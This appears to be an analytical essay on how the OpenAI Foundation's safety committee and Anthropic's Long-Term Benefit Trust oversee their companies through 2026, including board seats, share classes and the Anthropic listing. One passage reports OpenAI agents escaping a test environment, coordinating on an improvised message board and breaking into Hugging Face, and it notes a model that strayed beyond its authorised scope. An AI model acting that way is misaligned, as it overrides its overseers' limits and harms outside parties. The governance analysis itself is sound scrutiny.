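Suppose first that testers find the model can help an amateur break into hospital computers. As a Foundation director, Okafor owes her duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. As a company director, she would normally have to weigh the lost sales, but because this is a safety and security matter, the charter requires her to consider only the mission. Both roles therefore require the same thing of her, and she should not count the $500 million in either.

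Suppose the tests find nothing wrong, and the company wants to sell the model only to large corporations for the first year, at a high price. Okafor believes that a cheap public version would benefit more people. As a company director, she must balance that benefit against stockholders' returns, and she could in good faith vote for the expensive plan. As a Foundation director, she has no duty to maximise anyone's profits and may think the plan is wrong. But the SSC's approval right doesn't cover pricing. The Foundation could press the company to change the plan, but its only other option would be to replace the company's directors, including Okafor.

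The hardest case lies between these two. Some engineers ask for another month to test an unlikely but serious risk, and management describes the request as a scheduling question. Okafor may weigh the $500 million on the company's board if the question is about scheduling, but not if it is about safety, so whoever classifies it largely decides which duty applies. The SSC could settle the question by requiring the tests, but only if someone tells it about them.

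Okafor might also reason that higher sales serve humanity by raising the value of the Foundation's shares, which pay for medical research. The charter rule appears to exclude this argument on safety questions, because the Foundation is a stockholder. The argument is still tempting, and the warrant makes it more so. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that a reward for tenfold growth could bias the SSC towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

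### What the SSC did in its first year

The best evidence that the SSC has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested delays of two models, and that its requests for more information before final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

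A larger test came that July, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

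Staff and management appear to have made all of these decisions. The SSC's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. But the SSC's mandate also covers the safety of model development, and it can require safety measures at any stage. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it took any action. If nobody told it about the warnings in June, its information was inadequate. If it knew about them and did nothing, that may have been disuse.

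After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company tightened its security requirements and paused much of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, until the work could meet them. On 1 September it classified Astra's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its safety framework. It began releasing the model the same week.

The SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report cited in the Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). If so, the committee must at least have allowed Astra's release. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1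 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Decision in 2026 | Who is known to have acted | What is not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Formal delays of two models, disclosed in May | The SSC | Which models, when and why |
| Resuming cyber tests on 7 July | The company | Whether the SSC knew of the earlier escapes |
| Pausing Astra work in August | OpenAI, which announced it as a company decision | Whether the SSC required, approved or only heard of it |
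| Releasing Astra in September | OpenAI, with the SSC holding the final say | How the committee voted and what conditions it set |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September | OpenAI | Whether management or the SSC decided |

When OpenAI announces that "OpenAI" has paused or shelved something, managers may have acted on their own, so the announcement alone does not show that the Foundation's oversight worked. Their reasons could include reputation, legal risk and a coming stock market listing as well as safety. A pause that managers choose freely is good evidence of caution, but it does not show that the SSC could have imposed the pause over their objections.

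### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. But according to the Foundation's announcement, he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, like Kolter.

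Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he believes AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that capabilities could then grow faster than developers can make the systems safe. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control was 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

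He added that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The SSC's decisions currently fail that standard because the committee has published almost nothing verifiable.

Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal would prevent him from helping to judge the models of OpenAI's competitors while he sits on OpenAI's board. Both recusals apply only to his government work, so he can still take part in the SSC's decisions.

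His appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's summary of the commitment lists two such directors as the requirement, and Christiano is the second. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors at that time should arguably have left the company's board, but it could also mean anyone who is a director when the year ends. The OpenAI Report Card, a website that grades OpenAI on its commitments and is generally harsh, treats the requirement as met.

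Christiano adds expertise to the SSC and is more independent of the company than most of his colleagues. He cannot outvote the nine directors who sit on both boards. But he has publicly called the industry's safety efforts inadequate, so his resignation or dissent would attract attention, which may give him more influence than his single vote does.

### What the critics found after a year

In its September 2026 assessment of the 20 commitments, written before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three and partly compliant with one. The others were uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumptions are almost as important as the three findings of potential noncompliance, because they cover matters as central as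 the SSC's contractual approval right and the meetings with the attorneys general. Even lawyers who followed the agreements closely could not check whether OpenAI was keeping many of its commitments.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but the critics found no public sign that it had hired anyone to help the SSC oversee the company, and it had no chief executive. The critics doubted that a few part-time directors could supervise safety at a company with thousands of employees.

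They listed this as a possible breach of the company's duty to supply resources. But the Foundation makes the final decision about what it reasonably needs, so it could ask for a dedicated team, and the company would be contractually obliged to provide one. If the SSC has no such team, the Foundation's own directors may be responsible. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Taylor may only have meant that the Foundation does no research itself. Still, the Foundation can halt the company's releases through the SSC, and Taylor chairs both boards.

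The critics also faulted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds for its models. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework set no detailed safeguards for a model with critical capabilities, so OpenAI had to devise them as it went when Astra reached that level. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework.

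In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. The new policy mostly covers models released to outsiders, while the older framework also applies to models used inside OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, where the legally enforceable policy is weakest.

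The OpenAI Report Card, published a year after the agreements, reached a similar view on control and a harsher one on safety. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards. It also cited a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares, and Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Such holdings give the people who decide on a deal a personal interest in it, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly. The public cannot see how the boards handled the conflict.

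The Report Card criticizes OpenAI in its summary for closing four safety teams since the restructuring, but its details spread the closures over about two years, so some came earlier. It also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The memorandum doesn't expressly require this, and only places a general obligation on the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs.

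The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI's tax filing used to include "safely" in its description of the mission and no longer does. This did not change the mandate. Under the California memorandum, the binding mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which had to stay the same. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on this point, and the OpenAI Charter, which the company must keep publishing, has long-term safety among its principles. The new wording matters mainly as a sign of what OpenAI chooses to emphasise, and is far less serious than a change to the certificate would be.

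OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* defends the overall structure as the strongest form of mission-focused governance in the industry. Before the deal closed, OpenAI said its charter would ensure that the mission always guided safety decisions. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI has also disputed a watchdog's claim that one of its model releases broke California's AI safety law, and has asked the state's governor to strengthen that law with independent audits and shutdown controls. None of these responses discloses what the SSC decided about Astra or about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

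### The attorneys general and the stock market plans

In September 2026 Bonta's office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the OpenAI Report Card. This is a more forceful step than the regular meetings because investigators can seek records that OpenAI has not published, which could show when the SSC learned of the escapes and what it did. The investigation does not establish that OpenAI broke the memorandum, and it may focus on other laws.

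The annual report is a simpler test. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and asked OpenAI to state in it how often the SSC had intervened and what staff the committee had. The memorandum requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission but does not list what it must contain, so a long account of the Foundation's grants might meet the requirement without explaining how the Foundation oversees the company.

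OpenAI wants to sell shares to the public. On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In May 2026, Gold and Delouya wrote in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that the company planned to list later that year. By August, its chief financial officer was telling employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

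A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares would still carry the sole right to appoint directors. If OpenAI wanted to weaken that right to attract investors, it would need the Foundation's written approval, and the attorneys general would get 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing.

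Even if they do, the pressures on the directors will change. New share sales would shrink the Foundation's stake, which Not For Private Gain estimated might already have fallen to about 22 percent after a funding round in March 2026. At that level, removing a director would take the votes of about 86 percent of the other shares, down from 90 percent. Stockholders with much smaller holdings than they need now could also sue over how the directors strike the PBC balance. The mission-only rule should protect a director who delays a model for safety, but only if the board can show that it treated the delay as a safety decision.

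## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 to 2026

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can choose most of the company's directors but do not sit on its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of the OpenAI Charter.

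After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, TIME reported in May 2024. That answer would reassure investors more than the public, because a trust that can never cause such a crisis may also be unable to stop the company when the trust's mandate requires it.

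### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was first due to elect a director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had law professors and corporate lawyers improve the legal structure and look for weaknesses in it. When its Series C round closed in 2023, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

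Class T stock is worth very little as an investment. Its value lies in the right to elect and remove directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. The trust was to elect a majority within four years even if the company missed those milestones. Anthropic also created a board seat for the Series C and later investors.

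Anthropic said it phased in the trust's power partly to allow time to correct an experimental structure. It also said that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that checks matter more as the company grows and affects more people outside it.

The trust has seats for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the trust under Delaware law. The voting trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits. The company pays them only for their time and service, as it explained when the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee.

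The trust's purpose matches the company's. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and with the interests of people its conduct affects. A trustee who ignored either stockholders or the public would depart from this mandate. Drift is hard to prove because trustees can defend most decisions as one way of balancing these interests.

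Trustees serve one-year terms, so they regularly reconsider whether each colleague should stay. Before electing anyone new, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers describe this as a veto, but it gives the company some influence over who oversees it.

The company can refuse the trustees' requests for information in order to protect customers' confidentiality, or because answering would take clearly unreasonable expense or effort, far beyond any benefit to the trust. Neither reason seems to justify withholding the results of a safety test. But Morley and colleagues give these only as examples, and they don't explain who decides when the trustees and the company disagree.

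The company must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and a transfer of a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's and its lawyers' accounts of the original design mention no such veto, so the report may be referring to what the trust could achieve through a board majority.

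Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust or its rights.

| Who must agree | When they can use this route |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time |
| The trustees and the company's directors | Until the trustees can elect a majority of the board |
| A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | At any time, but the required share rises as the trust gains power |

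The time limit on the second route makes sense because, without it, trustees who controlled the board could use directors they had chosen to rewrite their own powers. The third route is the override, which Anthropic said it needed because few people get a structure like this right on the first try. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

### Nine trustees in three years

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since added four.

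| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | By April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit | 2023 | January 2026 |
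| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a nonprofit | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
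| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving |

The trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left. After Christiano resigned to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, three people ran it for more than a year. Fontaine's appointment raised the number to four. In January 2026 Bahl and Robinson left as Cuéllar joined, leaving three trustees. When Bernanke joined in July, the company planned to have a fifth trustee appointed, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. But Cuéllar left the next month, and Stubbs's appointment in October left one seat empty.

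The founding trustees who left in 2026 did not complain in public. In Anthropic's announcement of their departure (Anthropic, 2026), Robinson praised how well the company's commitment to safety had endured, and Bahl praised how seriously its leaders took safety. People rarely criticise a company in its own announcement, so these remarks are weak evidence that the trust was working well.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to please its executives, even if he owns none of its shares. Neither Anthropic's 2023 account nor its lawyers' mentions a waiting period before a trustee can join the company.

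### The directors the trust elected

By May 2024 Anthropic had passed the fundraising milestones that would increase the trust's power that year. TIME, which had seen the company's incorporation documents, reported that the trust could elect two of the five directors from July and three from November. The trust had just elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent.

| Director | When the trust could fill the seat | When the director joined |
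|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | 2023 | May 2024; left in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | July 2024 | May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft (probably a trust appointee) | November 2024 | February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis | After the board grew to seven seats | April 2026 |

Hastings joined ten months after the trust gained the right to a second director. If Liddell was the trust's third director, he joined fifteen months after it could have elected a third. By then the board had grown, so the trust needed a fourth director for a majority. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had appointed Narasimhan and that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." The majority came seventeen months later than the schedule TIME had reported, but within the four years Anthropic had originally allowed.

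The announcement listed all seven directors but did not say which four were the trust's. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were three of them. Stockholders elected Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, so the fourth must have been either Liddell or Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. It cannot have been both, because the trust would then have had a majority before Narasimhan joined.

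When Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment in February, it did not say who had chosen him, though it had credited the trust with choosing Kreps and Hastings. Partly for this reason, Kingston, a professor of business ethics, came to think Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors. If so, the majority meant to hold management to account included the company's second most senior manager.

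Liddell is more likely to hold one of the trust's seats. In Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, loops found two seats for directors elected by common stockholders, one for an investors' director and four for the trust. The two Amodeis fit the common stockholders' seats and Razavi the investors' seat, which leaves Liddell with one of the trust's. This is an inference from a later version of the charter, but it accounts for every director. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by making this clear in its February announcement.

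The trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May and left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. The trust still had the right to four of the seven seats. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split evenly between the two groups.

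The trustees could have solved this by electing someone, but on 7 October, more than four months after Kreps left, the seat was still empty. A careful search takes time, and Anthropic's search for its first trustees took a year. No split vote is known from those months, so the vacancy may have done no harm. But the trustees let their strongest power lapse for much of the time that the company was preparing to go public and making difficult decisions about safety.

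### Is the trust powerless?

Critics began arguing in 2024 that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. They objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, that stockholders could override the trust, and that the trust had been slow to elect directors. As founding trustees left, some critics added that too few of the new trustees knew about AI safety.

Journalists and critics could read Anthropic's charter, which sets out the classes of stock and how many directors each can elect, but not the trust agreement, which governs the trust itself. loops found references in the charter to an unpublished "Voting Agreement" to which the trust is a party, and warned that it could require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. As late as 22 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

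Anthropic has defended the trust as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. That justifies changing the terms as it learns, but it is a poor reason to keep them secret, because outsiders cannot judge an experiment without knowing its conditions. Although companies often keep agreements with investors private, this trust exists partly to benefit people who will never sign a contract with Anthropic, and they can learn how it protects them only if the terms are public.

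Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a stock market listing, confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove directors who will together make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The filing therefore contradicts the claim that the trust has no real power, but it also confirms that nearly all of that power lies in choosing directors.

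Critics worried most about the stockholder override. It could matter even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who expected to lose a dispute might not start one. How serious the threat was depended on the unpublished voting thresholds. If removing the trust's powers took 85 percent of the votes, holders of slightly more than 15 percent could block the removal, but if it took 60 percent, a few large investors might be able to remove those powers quickly.

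Amazon and Google were the obvious candidates, since they had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by May 2024. The company's registration statement later eased this worry by reporting that its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N stock, which generally has no vote. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies Amazon and Google as two of these partners.

loops found no provision in the charter that lets other stockholders override the trust. The charter does allow Class T stock to be converted into common stock, but only if the trust consents and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agree. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement. This would fit what Morley and colleagues described in 2023, if stockholders can change the trust itself without first changing its stock. The critics were therefore right that an override existed, and nobody outside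 could tell how easy it was to use. Under the arrangements for the listing, thezvi writes, the founders can overrule the trust together with employees.

Some critics also suspected that the rule letting the company and certain groups of stockholders "enforce" the trust was a second override. They probably misunderstood it, because any purpose trust needs someone who can take its trustees to court for breaking the rules. But the rule is biased, because stockholders who think the trustees neglected profits may be able to sue, while members of the public who think the trustees neglected safety cannot.

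The complaint that the trust was slow to use its powers has held up better. Anthropic's best reply is that it planned a gradual start and promised a majority only by 2027. It also raised money so quickly that the trust gained the right to elect directors sooner than it might have expected. But the phase-in was meant to limit how many directors the trustees could elect, and it does not explain why they left seats empty that they had the right to fill. The trust was also short of trustees for much of this period, which left those serving less time to look for directors.

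The trust is not known to have removed any director or publicly opposed the company. It may have influenced decisions in private, as Anthropic expected it to do most of the time, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman had little standing with investors or staff. The trust has an advantage here because it has chosen directors who have run large companies, and employees and investors might take them more seriously if they ever had to oppose Amodei. But these directors might also be slower to oppose him, because they learned in their careers to value what he is trying to build.

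### Fewer AI safety specialists

The original trustees included Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, and Matheny, whose organisation studies security and technology policy. By October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, an economist and an astrophysicist. Christiano had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Kingston thought in 2026 that the trust was well placed to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less well placed to consider the risk that people could lose control of AI systems. thezvi calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still says in its registration statement that the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees have expertise in the last three, but none of them made a career in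 AI safety.

Anthropic has answered that advanced AI will affect much more than technology. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, Amodei said that keeping democracies ahead in responsible AI development was essential to global security. Shah, the trust's chair, made a similar case for Cuéllar, who had also co-led a California working group on advanced AI models. Bernanke's work on financial crises is relevant to a technology that could disrupt the whole economy. He had also shown concern about AI's greatest danger by endorsing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

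Trustees need to ask the right questions and recognise a poor answer, even if they cannot test a model themselves. Stubbs, a physicist who has advised the US government on defence and technology, may do both well. Yet a body of five could include experts in economics and diplomacy and still keep one seat for someone who has worked on AI safety, who would be more likely to notice when the company's technical explanations left something out.

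The directors' backgrounds make the gap more important. Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the trust chose Hastings for his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for overseeing the development of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Experience with drug approvals is useful for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But the committee will have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to understand AI, and the trustees are not well equipped to correct its mistakes.

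### The 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will judge and limit the dangers of its models as they become more capable. The policy included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

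Anthropic had written in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with this kind of choice. One of its examples was making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, which the rewrite replaced, the board approved changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees could advise on changes but not veto them. If they objected strongly, they could say so publicly or replace the directors they had elected.

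The trustees were also in a weak position that month. Two of the five trustee seats were empty, Cuéllar had been a trustee for only about a month, and Shah was the only original trustee left. The board had six members, and Liddell had joined less than two weeks before the new policy took effect on 24 February. If he was the trust's appointee, the trust had chosen three of the six directors, who could not outvote the other three. If the trustees had filled their board seats as soon as they could, their directors might have been able to decide the matter.

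A conscientious trustee could have supported the rewrite. If Anthropic stopped while less careful competitors continued, it might lose customers, researchers and influence without making the world safer. According to thezvi's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic still takes this view and will not slow its development alone, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. The trust's mandate also requires it to consider stockholders, who would lose money if the company paused.

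But a pledge to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. If the company can drop it as competition increases, it offers little protection in the situation it was written for. A trustee who took this view could reasonably have asked for a narrower change, such as allowing Anthropic to continue only if the trust or an outside evaluator agreed that a competitor was close behind.

The trustees' advice is not public. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April and Bernanke's in July, it described the trust's work in general terms and did not mention the policy. It also did not disclose in those announcements whether it had consulted the trustees early enough to influence the draft, or how the directors elected by the trust had voted. The trustees may have supported the change, objected to it and lost, or paid it little attention.

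The trust is not known to have removed any director over the rewrite, and it filled another board seat seven weeks later. This is weak evidence that the trustees did not consider the change serious enough to use their strongest power, and it does not show whether they thought the change was right.

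## What Anthropic's 2026 share structure does to the trust's power

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing stockholders had sold about 980 million of them at $83 each, and the first trade was at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion.

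After the listing, the trust can still elect four of the seven directors, which is its main power. But Anthropic also gave its founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters stockholders decide. The founders hold senior jobs in the company the trust oversees.

Anthropic added the founders' share late in the drafting. It submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June and revised it five times before filing publicly on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A lawyer who compared all seven versions writes in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) that the first draft had no founders' share and left control with the trust. By late September, Reuters had seen a draft that included the share.

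### Five classes of stock

A company can divide its stock into classes with different rights. Anthropic lists five on the cover of its registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1 percent of the vote | None |
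| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| A | The public, and the founders personally | General matters, with one vote per share | Full |

Only Class A shares were for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

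The number of votes attached to the founders' share adjusts so that the share always holds 50.1 percent of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. For every Class A vote, the founders' share carries 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 votes. If Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares, the founders would gain slightly more than a billion votes and keep their majority. If holders of a fifth of the Class A shares did not vote, the founders' share would make up nearly 56 percent of the votes cast.

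The share is held by Founder LLC, a company with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. Each founder's personal holding carries 1.6 percent of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they have 61.3 percent of the total vote.

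### Electing a director when the founders split

Suppose one of the three seats outside the trust's control comes up for election. Four founders support a candidate, and the other three founders and every outside investor oppose her. Those four are enough to direct the whole Class F share.

| Votes | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Class F share | 50.1 | 0 |
| Personal shares of the four founders | 6.4 | 0 |
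| Personal shares of the other three founders | 0 | 4.8 |
| All other Class A shares | 0 | 38.7 |
| Total | 56.5 | 43.5 |

She wins, assuming a simple majority in Founder LLC is enough to elect a director. According to Libnanews, some of the LLC's decisions require more.

The seven founders could fail to form a majority if one abstains or leaves the group and the other six split evenly, or if they divide among three candidates. The votes of their Class F share then generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, subject to a quorum. If the Class A holders favour a candidate by 60 to 40, she receives 29.94% of the total vote from them and 30.06% from the founders' share, so the final result is also 60 to 40. A deadlock among the founders therefore lets the Class A holders decide, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements first.

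### Removing a director whom the founders support

If the trustees want to remove a director from one of their own four seats and all seven founders want to keep him, the founders' 61.3 percent doesn't count, because Anthropic limits the Class F share to electing directors "other than the Class T directors". The trust owns the only Class T share, so it can remove him and choose a replacement.

The trust could not remove Dario Amodei from the board in this way, because he holds one of the stockholders' seats. But its four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him as chief executive, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws require a larger majority, as OpenAI's bylaws now do. Amodei would still be a director, and he and any three of the other founders could re-elect him and continue to decide general stockholder votes. The new chief executive would therefore have to work with them.

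The trustees would also need all four of their directors in place. During the summer of 2026, only three of the six sitting directors were theirs, because they had not replaced Jay Kreps.

The directors would also have to be willing to accept large losses for investors. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, but the directors they choose may. Financial Express reports that Reed Hastings had stock awards for 9,410 shares before the offering, and that a charitable fund he established had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Money in such a fund goes to charity, so this is a weaker conflict than a personal investment of that size would be.

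### Abolishing the trust's powers

According to thezvi, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This is plausible, but the press coverage of the filing doesn't confirm it or give the size of the vote required.

The founders' 50.1 percent is probably not enough by itself to end the trust's right to elect directors. Under Delaware's corporation law, a charter amendment that takes away a class of stock's special rights ordinarily needs that class's consent as well as a majority of the general vote. Even if every Class A holder voted for the change, the trust could block it because it owns the only Class T share. A merger can sometimes get around such a class vote, but the board must approve the merger first, and the trust chooses most of the board.

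An override would therefore need a special rule that Anthropic had already written into the charter or the trust agreement. Anthropic wrote such a rule in 2023, allowing a supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangements still have their own conditions for amendment.

Class E may be part of the new rule. These shares have no economic value and carry a vote only on limited matters, and thezvi writes that they expire when the founders' share does. That would fit a power that founders and employees exercise jointly. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with large pledges would have the most say.

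A higher threshold lets a smaller group of employees block an override. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an override requires the founders' share and 75 percent of the Class E votes, and that employees have 1,000 of those votes between them. Twenty early employees with 251 votes could then block it, even if all of their roughly 5,000 colleagues were in favour. If a simple majority were enough, those twenty could not block it alone.

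It is also possible that the 2023 rule survived and now counts general votes, in which case the founders would start with 61.3 percent. They would need about 35 percent of the remaining Class A votes to reach 75 percent, and about 61 percent to reach 85 percent. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders.

Under either version, nobody could override the trust without the founders while their share lasts. But four founders might not be enough if Founder LLC requires a larger majority for this decision.

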